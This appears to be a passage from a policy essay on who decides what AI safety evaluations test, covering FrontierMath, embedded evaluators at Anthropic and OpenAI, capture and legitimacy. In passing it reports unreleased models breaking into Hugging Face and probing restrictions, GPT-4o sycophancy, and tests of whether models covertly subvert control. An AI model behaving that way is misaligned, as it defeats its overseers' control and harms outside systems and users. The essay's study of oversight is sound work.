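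When a report arrives, the developer decides whether to add a permanent test for the problem. OpenAI tests new models against some of the attacks that earlier red-teamers found. It also retires tests that have become too easy, including two older ones for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other content. Retiring a test that every model passes saves effort, but if the old fault returns, nobody will notice unless another test covers it.

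Gaikwad's medical example shows another way to make these decisions. In 1993 a Food and Drug Administration guideline made including women in trials a standing expectation for drug developers. He wants benchmark makers to be similarly expected to account for the languages and places they cover, and he wants regular funding for evaluators outside the West. Under such a rule, a developer could still choose which incidents to turn into tests, but would find it harder to ignore the same groups of people every time.

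## Outside evaluators: who sets their scope and who pays

Independent evaluators cannot always choose what they test, because the developer often provides their funding, access or both. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is the best-known example of the trouble this can cause.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of new problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The leading models solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Many of the mathematicians had not known OpenAI was involved, and most outsiders learned of it only in January 2025, after a post on the online forum LessWrong.

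Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of about 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. It had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Epoch AI's contract barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 was announced. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner.

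OpenAI chose to pay for a test of advanced mathematics, and Epoch AI and the mathematicians chose the problems. That arrangement is fairly ordinary. The harm came from keeping OpenAI's role secret, because any mathematician who would have refused to work for OpenAI never got the chance. Readers in December also could not have known that the company announcing the score owned the test.

The evidence that OpenAI's access inflated its scores is much weaker. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, but this was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested the previous December, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different selection of problems. A better check is to compare a model's results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on the ones Epoch AI held back. Epoch AI did this in January 2026 with GPT-5.2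 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and the model did better on the held-back problems, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. However, that tier has only about 50 problems, and the result doesn't show whether access inflated o3's score.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they start work. It now also states publicly which problems OpenAI owns and which solutions OpenAI cannot see.

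### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much more about the terms of the agreements they announced in autumn 2026. These agreements also go further than a commissioned benchmark because they place outsiders inside the company.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it also gave them company equipment and a place to work. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

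METR's scope is broad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that embedded evaluators should check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. An evaluator with that scope can investigate the problems it finds instead of running one test that the company ordered.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI models automating research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It considered Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found that Anthropic's threat model omitted the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate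 the work completely.

Six months later, METR measured that acceleration itself. It published the results on 5 November, along with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and Anthropic disagreed. An evaluator with this much access can examine a question the company has neglected and argue about what the answer means, but the company still decides whether its own threshold has been reached.

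According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore could not check much of the argument. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, since a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research would be useful to any competitor. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, say that the redactions mattered, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

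Redactions had mattered less in the spring, when METR assessed the risk of misbehaviour by AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Redactions can therefore be nearly harmless or hide most of the evidence, depending on the subject. Evaluators who want the public to be able to check their work might end up preferring subjects that companies are relaxed about disclosing.

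### Paying the evaluator

METR says it takes no money from frontier AI companies. Anthropic, by contrast, will directly fund evaluations by the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture will place staff inside Anthropic to attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source exists yet.

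Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A big customer has good reasons to want a safe product, but it may not welcome a finding that would take the product away from tens of thousands of its staff. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out financial or operational dependence on the company being evaluated. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it is less clear that it could easily do without Claude Code.

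According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. Rules like this do more to protect the findings than the choice of what to test, because an evaluator who hopes for another contract can report honestly on everything it was asked to examine and still avoid proposing an unwelcome subject.

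### Four agreements at OpenAI

In 2025, OpenAI's outside testers needed the company's written approval before publishing anything, according to excerpts from their contracts. The contracts treated both the testers' work and the terms of the agreement as OpenAI's confidential information. A tester under these terms might have been unable to tell readers what it had not been allowed to test.

In September 2026, OpenAI set out four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information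 and ask for a delay.

| Evaluator | Agreed subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Safety practices, incidents, and the alignment of models and training | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports, with possible redactions |
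| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run; a test of monitoring is planned | METR publishes, with possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | One public report, with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models |

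All four outside organisations at OpenAI are examining alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. That is a sensible priority because OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. But none of the four agreements covers biological weapons, persuasion or the effects of chatbots on their users. Outside evaluators who choose their own subjects cover a wider range, as Reuel and colleagues found for bias, privacy and other social impacts.

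METR has the most freedom of the four. OpenAI chose the training run, its largest of the kind so far, and METR sets its own priorities within it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the work, which includes looking for failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR will be able to examine successive versions of the model, records of what the model did in training, and OpenAI's own records of misbehaviour. It can pursue problems that nobody had thought to test for, but it won't see any that arose in a different training run.

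Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will assess four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting human control;
- strong tests do not provoke them into subversion;
- they have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

The format fits Apollo Research's own preferences. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. A definite claim is easier to disprove than a general assurance, and the developer can't change what is being tested after seeing the result. However, an evaluator who checks only claims won't examine dangers the developer has made no claims about.

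Transluce's review bears most directly on who decides what to measure. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of selected tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. They can also run some of their own tests. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the participating staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

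Its agreement with OpenAI forbids it to publish results on models that the company uses only internally. This is a serious limit because the model that kept looking for ways around restrictions and the one that attacked Hugging Face were both unreleased when they misbehaved. The public could learn that OpenAI's tests work well on released models without hearing anything about the models that misbehaved. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's management, will get the complete report.

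Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings about the insides of models to make them safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It may be useful, but a company that hires a specialist to help its engineers hasn't submitted to an independent evaluation.

### Access to people

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

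Apollo Research can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

These rules affect what evaluators think to test. Von Arx pointed out that employees help outsiders notice what the outsiders have overlooked. For example, lunch with one of the OpenAI staff who were already worried about GPT-4o's sycophancy might have led an outsider to propose a test for it before the April 2025 update. Employees will probably say less to an evaluator if the company has to know about the conversation, even if it doesn't have to approve it.

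OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says it is giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. One of the critics, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and one of three safety employees it later dismissed. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have real employee-level access and are not "hired to do a specific job".

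His objection is strongest when the goal is to find unknown problems. A narrow assignment is a reasonable way to answer a question that everyone agrees is important, and it probably lets six people finish in four months. But OpenAI has a large say in which narrow assignments its outside evaluators get.

### The dispute over METR's ties

Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Curi reported in September that critics had singled out people at METR, partly for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to join METR.

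A METR spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well suited to evaluating its models.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that these ties would disqualify METR's staff under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. SE Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. This last point undermines the comparison with bank examiners, which Anthropic has used, because examiners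 work for a regulator and the bank can't dismiss them.

METR's record counts against the idea that friendship decides its conclusions. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and disputed the company's view of a threshold in November. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to publish either criticism. Still, friends can disagree in public, and both times METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low.

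The assumptions that evaluators share with company safety teams may be a bigger problem than friendships between them. Both groups have often read the same work, attended the same events and learned to worry about the same things, especially losing control of AI systems. They can be honest with each other and still overlook a harm that neither group thinks about much. Adding evaluators from medicine, education or consumer protection might fix this, but stricter rules on conflicts of interest would not.

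### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the companies' new commitments to access produce useful results. METR's November assessment shows why this is difficult. Its staff saw extensive private data, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it. The public saw less of the evidence and had even less chance of working out what it meant.

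Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors check accounts against accepted rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught a model to do well on them. Even an evaluator with complete freedom would face this difficulty when choosing tests.

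Cotra's argument is a reason to publish more of the evidence, so that researchers outside the company can suggest better tests. It also makes the evaluators' expertise important. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise said of the METR agreement that skilled evaluators and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Two California laws

In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on outside evaluation. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI developers' safety practices. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI evaluators. SB 53, the state's earlier law on frontier AI, lets developers choose their own tests.

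When State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, he proposed that private organisations submit plans for assessing and reducing AI risks, and that the attorney general decide which organisations to designate as verifiers. The verifiers would write the standards, and the state would judge whether those standards were good enough. This would move the choice of tests away from the developer. But if developers could choose among several verifiers, they might prefer the one with the easiest standards, and the state would have to prevent that when it approved the plans.

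AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public look them up and report misconduct. This registry could help a developer or a journalist find out who an auditor is, but it wouldn't determine what the auditor tests. It would not have prevented an agreement like the one between Epoch AI and OpenAI unless the auditor also had to disclose who paid for the test and who owned it.

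### How often companies visibly respond

A good test achieves little if the developer ignores the result. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies act on outside evaluators' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

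Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could indicate a credible safety hazard, and 179 of the 211 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and linked it to the finding. For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they found none.

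Governments visibly responded slightly more often. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, and the true figure may be much lower. A company can fix a weakness without announcing it, especially if the announcement would help attackers. It may also have found the problem before the outsiders did and have no reason to credit them. The study measures what the public can verify, and for most of these findings the public can't tell whether the company fixed the problem.

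The researchers also used the companies' own published safety frameworks to judge what counted as a hazard. This is fair to the companies, since they have said they care about these risks, and it makes the low rate of visible responses harder to excuse. But a finding about a harm that the frameworks omit would not have counted as a hazard, however serious it was. The study therefore can't show how companies treat outsiders who test for such harms, and companies may well respond to those findings even less often.

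Companies can voluntarily report how they respond to outside assessors' findings. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating what an attacker could do by retraining the model. OpenAI changed the method after their comments, recorded which recommendations it adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Casper and colleagues want formal rules for this kind of follow-up, based on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Such rules would give outsiders more influence over later tests, because a company that had to answer each finding in public would have more trouble dropping the subject from its next evaluation without explanation.

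## How the cases compare on coverage, capture and legitimacy

The table compares the methods described so far for choosing what a suite measures. Most rows are based on one or two cases, so the first row describes OpenAI better than it describes companies in general.

| Who chose | Coverage | Capture | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company (OpenAI) | Tracks biology, cyber capabilities and AI self-improvement; dropped persuasion in 2025 | The company sells the product it tests; nothing shows that sales drove the change | It published its criteria, but nobody outside had a vote |
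| The EU's drafters | Four risks for every signatory, plus each company's own search; discrimination no longer mandatory | AI companies had their own workshops with the chairs; nothing shows that these shortened the list | A law behind it, open comments and published drafts; appointed chairs decided |
| California's legislators | Weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control; no manipulation or slow harm | Developers pick their own tests and thresholds | Elected members passed the law openly |
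| China's standards bodies | 31 risks, without biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | The list protects the state from criticism | Published drafts, but no competitive national elections |
| US federal officials | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and Chinese propaganda | Misinformation is a reason to test foreign models only | An elected government with an unpublished framework |
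| Experts (virologists) | Detailed laboratory knowledge; a poor guide to what novices can do | An industry body helped fund the laboratory trial, with no authority over its design | They know the subject, which does not qualify them to rank harms |
| Crowds | Everyday requests or academic puzzles; very little on rare dangers | Arena earns money from companies it ranks | Anyone can vote in Arena, but its staff make the rules |
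| Red-teamers and people who report failures | Good after a visible failure; poor for harms nobody reports | The developer decides which failures become tests | Local people can contribute, but developers need not listen |
| Outside evaluators | Deep work on alignment; little on biology, persuasion or effects on users in the OpenAI agreements | The company influences scope and access, and sometimes pays | They publish findings, but the people affected have no say |

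Company staff and the evaluators who work alongside them know the models best, but they have a weak claim to decide for everyone else. California's legislators have a much stronger claim, but they left the choice of tests to the companies.

### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Single cases can't show how common coverage gaps are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns across 210 benchmarks. The researchers searched a preprint library and the papers of major conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness for benchmarks connected with terms such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy". They classified the benchmarks in batches and stopped at 210 because they had found no new patterns after the first 160. One researcher classified each benchmark and another checked the result.

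They sorted the benchmarks by how much people know about the risk.

| State of knowledge | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| People know about the risk and understand it | Offensive text, or a fixed set of known tricks for getting round safeguards | 170 |
| People expect the risk but don't fully understand it | A search for new tricks of the same kind | 33 |
| Other researchers understand the risk, but safety testers overlook it | How a model copes with data unlike its training data | 5 |
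| Nobody foresaw the risk | Unexpected behaviour when several models interact | 2 |

Of the benchmarks in the review, 81% test for known and understood risks. This is partly because a fixed set of questions can hardly test for a harm that nobody has imagined. Red-teamers and embedded evaluators do more to look for such harms, but the review does not cover their reports or companies' confidential tests. Still, a company that built its suite from published benchmarks would mostly test for familiar harms.

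Perez and colleagues had a language model write the tests for one of the two benchmarks in the last row, and they discovered sycophancy. Researchers therefore knew about it well before OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. Even after researchers find a harm, someone has to decide to include it in the suite.

In 143 of the benchmarks (68%), the model gives a single answer to a single question. Such tests cannot reveal the problems that OpenAI found only in long conversations. The makers of only 72 benchmarks (34%) said which risks they had left out.

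Yu and colleagues treat their counts as indicative. They sorted by state of knowledge, so the counts also can't show whether, for example, privacy gets more tests than biology. Their closer look at one benchmark, AIR 2024, gives some idea of coverage by subject. Its makers drew their categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, then compared three earlier benchmarks against those categories. The most comprehensive one covered 71% of the detailed categories. The gaps included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups.

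A list drawn from laws and company policies contains only harms that some institution has already named. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI policy overlooks addiction and deskilling, which is the loss of abilities that people stop using. It links current priorities to company-led initiatives and technical research. OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance come fairly close to measuring addiction, but none of the suites described so far tests whether people lose skills by relying on a model.

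### Estimating what two lists miss

If there are two lists of harms, a method from ecology can give a rough estimate of how many harms are missing from a list. Biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, then catch a second group. If the tagged animals have mixed with the rest, their share of the second catch should be about the same as their share of the whole population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in software, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes a version with two inspectors looking for defects.

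Harms can take the place of animals. Suppose one group lists n₁ harms, another lists n₂, and m harms appear on both lists. If the groups worked independently, the first list should contain about the same share of the second list as it does of all N harms:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If two lists of 40 and 30 harms share 20, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The combined list has 50 harms, so about 10 are probably missing from both.

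Now suppose the second group trained at the same universities as the first and reads the same papers, and 27 of its 30 harms are already on the first list. The estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 27, or about 44. The combined list has 43 harms, so it looks nearly complete even if there are really 60 and 17 are missing. The like-minded group added only three harms to the first list, while the independent group added ten. People with different backgrounds therefore add more harms, and the overlap between their lists gives a better estimate of how many are still missing.

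The estimate can also be too high. If an evaluator deliberately looks for harms a company missed, the two lists will have few harms in common, and an overlap of ten would give an estimate of 120. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), which applies the method to medical records, warns that the result is biased when assumptions about how the lists depend on each other are wrong. The basic formula also assumes that every harm is equally easy to find. In practice, conspicuous harms tend to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither, which makes the estimate too low.

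The formula can fail badly on real lists. OpenAI's four categories from 2023 match the EU's four risks almost one for one, so the estimate is 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, which implies that neither list missed anything. China's 31 risks overlap so little with the EU's four that the formula gives a very large number, or no answer if there is no overlap. The result also depends on whether "CBRN" counts as one harm or four. Still, a tester who already had the EU's list would clearly gain little from OpenAI's and much more from China's, which lists nine kinds of discrimination.

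To get a meaningful estimate, two groups would have to agree in advance how finely to divide harms, then write their lists without seeing each other's. An AI system could write one of the lists, but it might well have been trained on the same papers the other group had read.

A developer who calls a model safe because of its test results is assuming that the testers considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) would require developers to state this assumption and publish their reasons for it, and would have outside experts review those reasons. They think a developer might be able to justify the assumption for misuse by people, if its evaluators can find every method an attacker could find. They are much less hopeful about AI systems that act on their own, which may find methods no human has thought of.

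They would halt development wherever the reasons are inadequate. They also believe that developers cannot currently justify many such assumptions, so their rule could stop much frontier development now. Readers will disagree about whether that is a reason to reject the rule. A government could require the explanation without the automatic halt, and people would at least learn which harms a developer had considered and left out.

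### Opportunity for capture, and evidence of it

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports that most of the organisations behind the main frontier evaluation suites have ties of employment, funding or access to the developers they evaluate. These ties create an opportunity for capture, but they don't show that it happened. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence is the cause. Meeting a similar standard for an evaluation suite would require showing that it measures the wrong things because of somebody's influence.

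The public interest is hard to define. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, and the experts named 14 goals for regulation. Most did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about its influence. In 15 of the interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, which includes companies' choice of metrics for safety or fairness. One expert objected that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the ultimate goal of AI ethics while ignoring larger problems such as inequality.

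Causes are harder still to establish. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports 249 examples of corporate capture in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. The researchers identified them using a list of 27 patterns, such as former officials taking jobs with AI companies. This is a good way to find leads, but an event can fit a pattern without having changed any policy.

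A rule that matches a company's wishes doesn't prove capture either, as *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. To find out why the EU's drafters dropped discrimination, a researcher could sort the 336 submissions on the second draft by author and request, then check whose requests the chairs followed.

Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material. But the researchers did not measure whether officials took anyone's advice, and written comments don't show what was said in private meetings.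 Even when a regulator cites a comment, the comment may have had little influence. In an earlier study of 854 federal rules, about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Different kinds of capture would leave different evidence. If money influences what a suite measures, there might be a record of a payer rejecting a test, or paid evaluators might consistently avoid subjects that unpaid ones examine. The closest evidence in the cases is one anonymous developer's remark to Reuel and colleagues that business interests or regulation often determine which evaluations are run. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) warns that private regulators who sell their services to AI companies might help those companies cheat on the government's goals.

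People can look for such a pattern only if evaluators and researchers disclose who pays them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 17-author paper on AI policy did not disclose five authors' ties to for-profit companies. FrontierMath had a similar disclosure problem. Branford and Kraft (2026) go too far when they write in *The Benchmark Trap* that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", because nobody has shown that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath raised its scores.

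Their broader argument is stronger. They think benchmarking can favour rich laboratories through many ordinary decisions, each of them defensible. An investigator who looks for one decision and the influence behind it could therefore miss the problem.

A company that controls access can influence an evaluator without paying it. The best evidence of this would be a record of what the evaluator asked for and what the company refused, like the one Transluce has promised. Showing that access also influenced the choice of tests would require an example of an evaluator dropping a subject to keep its access. None of the cases includes one, though such an evaluator would have little reason to admit it.

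Capture through shared careers and ideas is harder to investigate because it can happen without anyone applying pressure. *Both eyes open* (2023) points out that the people qualified to regulate an industry often have the same training and contacts as the people who work in it, which can lead to group-think about the risks. METR's social ties to AI companies fit this description, but nobody can tell from a list of those ties what METR would have examined without them.

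A better test would be to have company safety staff, outside evaluators, and a group of doctors and teachers each list the harms they would test for. If the evaluators' list nearly matched the company's and the doctors and teachers' list was very different, shared ideas would be a likely explanation. Without such a comparison, either group-think or the attack on Hugging Face could explain why all four of OpenAI's outside evaluators are working on alignment.

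Officials can also steer a suite towards their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture by industry is far from the only problem with a central regulator. The cases include written government instructions, which are evidence of actual steering and not just the opportunity for it. China's list protects the socialist system and the national image. The White House told NIST to remove misinformation and climate change from its guide to AI risks. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture would exclude both examples unless industry had caused them.

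### Participation, procedure and results

Political scientists have long argued about what makes the EU's decisions legitimate, since unelected officials make many of them. *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2006) distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from a government's responsiveness to what people want, from output legitimacy, which comes from institutions that generally solve people's common problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process between input and output. *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) judges that process by its efficiency, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

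The three kinds of legitimacy cannot freely replace one another. Schmidt thinks good results can make up for low participation, or the reverse, but Scharpf denies that either can fully replace the other. Schmidt also thinks that even an excellent procedure cannot make up for poor results or low participation. A bad procedure can discredit both. In 1999 the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned over charges of nepotism and improper contracts, and the scandal overshadowed its achievements. OpenAI's secret role in FrontierMath did similar damage to the benchmark on a much smaller scale.

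An evaluation suite is especially hard to judge by its results. If no disaster follows a release, the suite may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous. A company therefore can't easily defend its choice of tests by pointing to a good record. It has to rely more on procedure and participation, but most of the companies' procedures give outsiders no vote.

In Scharpf's account, a policy needs a stronger justification when it interferes with people's lives, liberty, property or deeply held values. A company deciding whether to look for signs that its chatbot can manipulate voters owes the public much more explanation than a website that ranks coding assistants, which owes very little. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) describes the general problem as private actors exercising public-facing authority that nobody has recognisably given them. He adds that even a perfectly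 benevolent AI could provoke a crisis of legitimacy.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a scale for grading such arrangements, from "strong" to "failing". California's definition of catastrophic risk would score well because legislators debated and passed it in public. The White House framework would probably count as "strained", since an elected president ordered it but the public can't read it. OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion would be "failing" if choosing what to test amounts to quasi-governmental authority, because private actors made the decision without answering to the people affected.

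OpenAI could object that in 2025 it was only managing its own product. That was fair at the time, but the objection gets weaker as governments build on companies' frameworks. California can now fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, so developers in effect write part of the rule.

### Experts and the people at risk

Many people think technical content should be left to experts, and Scharpf's description of independent agencies suggests this is acceptable when the experts answer to someone accountable to the public. Central bankers make important decisions without standing for election, but legislators set their goals and can reverse their choices or end their independence. Similarly, virologists can write the biology tests if someone accountable to the public has decided that biology matters and can replace them. This argument does not justify a committee whose members and goals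 are chosen by a company.

The argument for experts also assumes that people can separate questions of fact from questions of value. Sometimes they can. Suppose experts study a model's test results and put the chance that it is dangerous at 5%. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and D the cost of needlessly holding back a safe one. Holding the model back is the better choice if

0.05 × H > 0.95 × D

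which means that H must be more than 19 times D. Someone who considers the harm 100 times as bad as the delay would wait, and someone who considers it ten times as bad would release the model. The experts can supply the 5%, but virology can't tell anyone how bad a delay is compared with an epidemic.

An expert's number often contains a judgement about values. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health. They took a clinical scale with four levels of need, from 0 to 3, and used expert judgement to weight the levels 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Ten poor answers at level 1 therefore count as much as one equally poor answer at level 3. Clinicians know far more than most people about what happens to teenagers at each level, but a parent could accept their account and still reject the weights, and a parent who saw only the final score wouldn't know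 about them.

Labels can hide the same kind of judgement. Yu and colleagues cite research in which men rated the same chatbot answers as less toxic than women did. If a benchmark's makers settle such disagreements by majority vote, what counts as toxic depends on who the raters are. Adding raters would measure the disagreement more precisely, but it wouldn't show whose standard to use.

Weighting tests only by how common each harm is amounts to deciding that severity doesn't matter, though it may seem purely factual. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of harmful requests that a model answered by how often people made such requests in a large collection of real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the result for sexual content was about 1,000 times the result for self-harm. A suite that used these results as weights would barely test for self-harm. The researchers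 warn that frequency doesn't measure severity.

The opposite view is that the people who bear the risks should choose what the tests measure. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) argues that communities affected by an AI system should help define the criteria for evaluating it. This works well when the community is easy to identify and its members can recognise the harm. Nigerian health workers knew what young smokers believed, and midwives know which symptoms a patient might mention. Such people contribute facts as well as values, so their participation can make the tests both better and fairer.

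It works less well for a pandemic, which could kill anyone. Scharpf points out that not every group of people is a political community in which a majority can legitimately bind the rest. The potential victims of a pandemic have no shared elections or parliament, and most have never thought about how a model might help someone grow a virus. Their interests also conflict. A scientist who needs a model's help with a vaccine and a person who fears a terrorist are both at risk if the test designers choose badly. Elected governments can partly represent these people, but each leaves out everyone abroad.

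### Secrecy, speed and depth

Even people who agreed on who should choose what to measure would face some awkward compromises. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes problems with both open and closed tests. Old public questions probably end up in models' training data, while private tests limit access and depend on their owners' goodwill.

The reasons for hiding the questions in a biology or cyber test rarely apply to the categories, their weights or the score that triggers action. But some categories are sensitive, for example if naming one would reveal a new method of attack. In such cases, an independent reviewer could read the secret part and report whether it matches the published description.

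Secrecy about results is harder to resolve. After Anthropic's redactions, readers could see which subject METR had chosen but could not judge whether METR had measured the right things.

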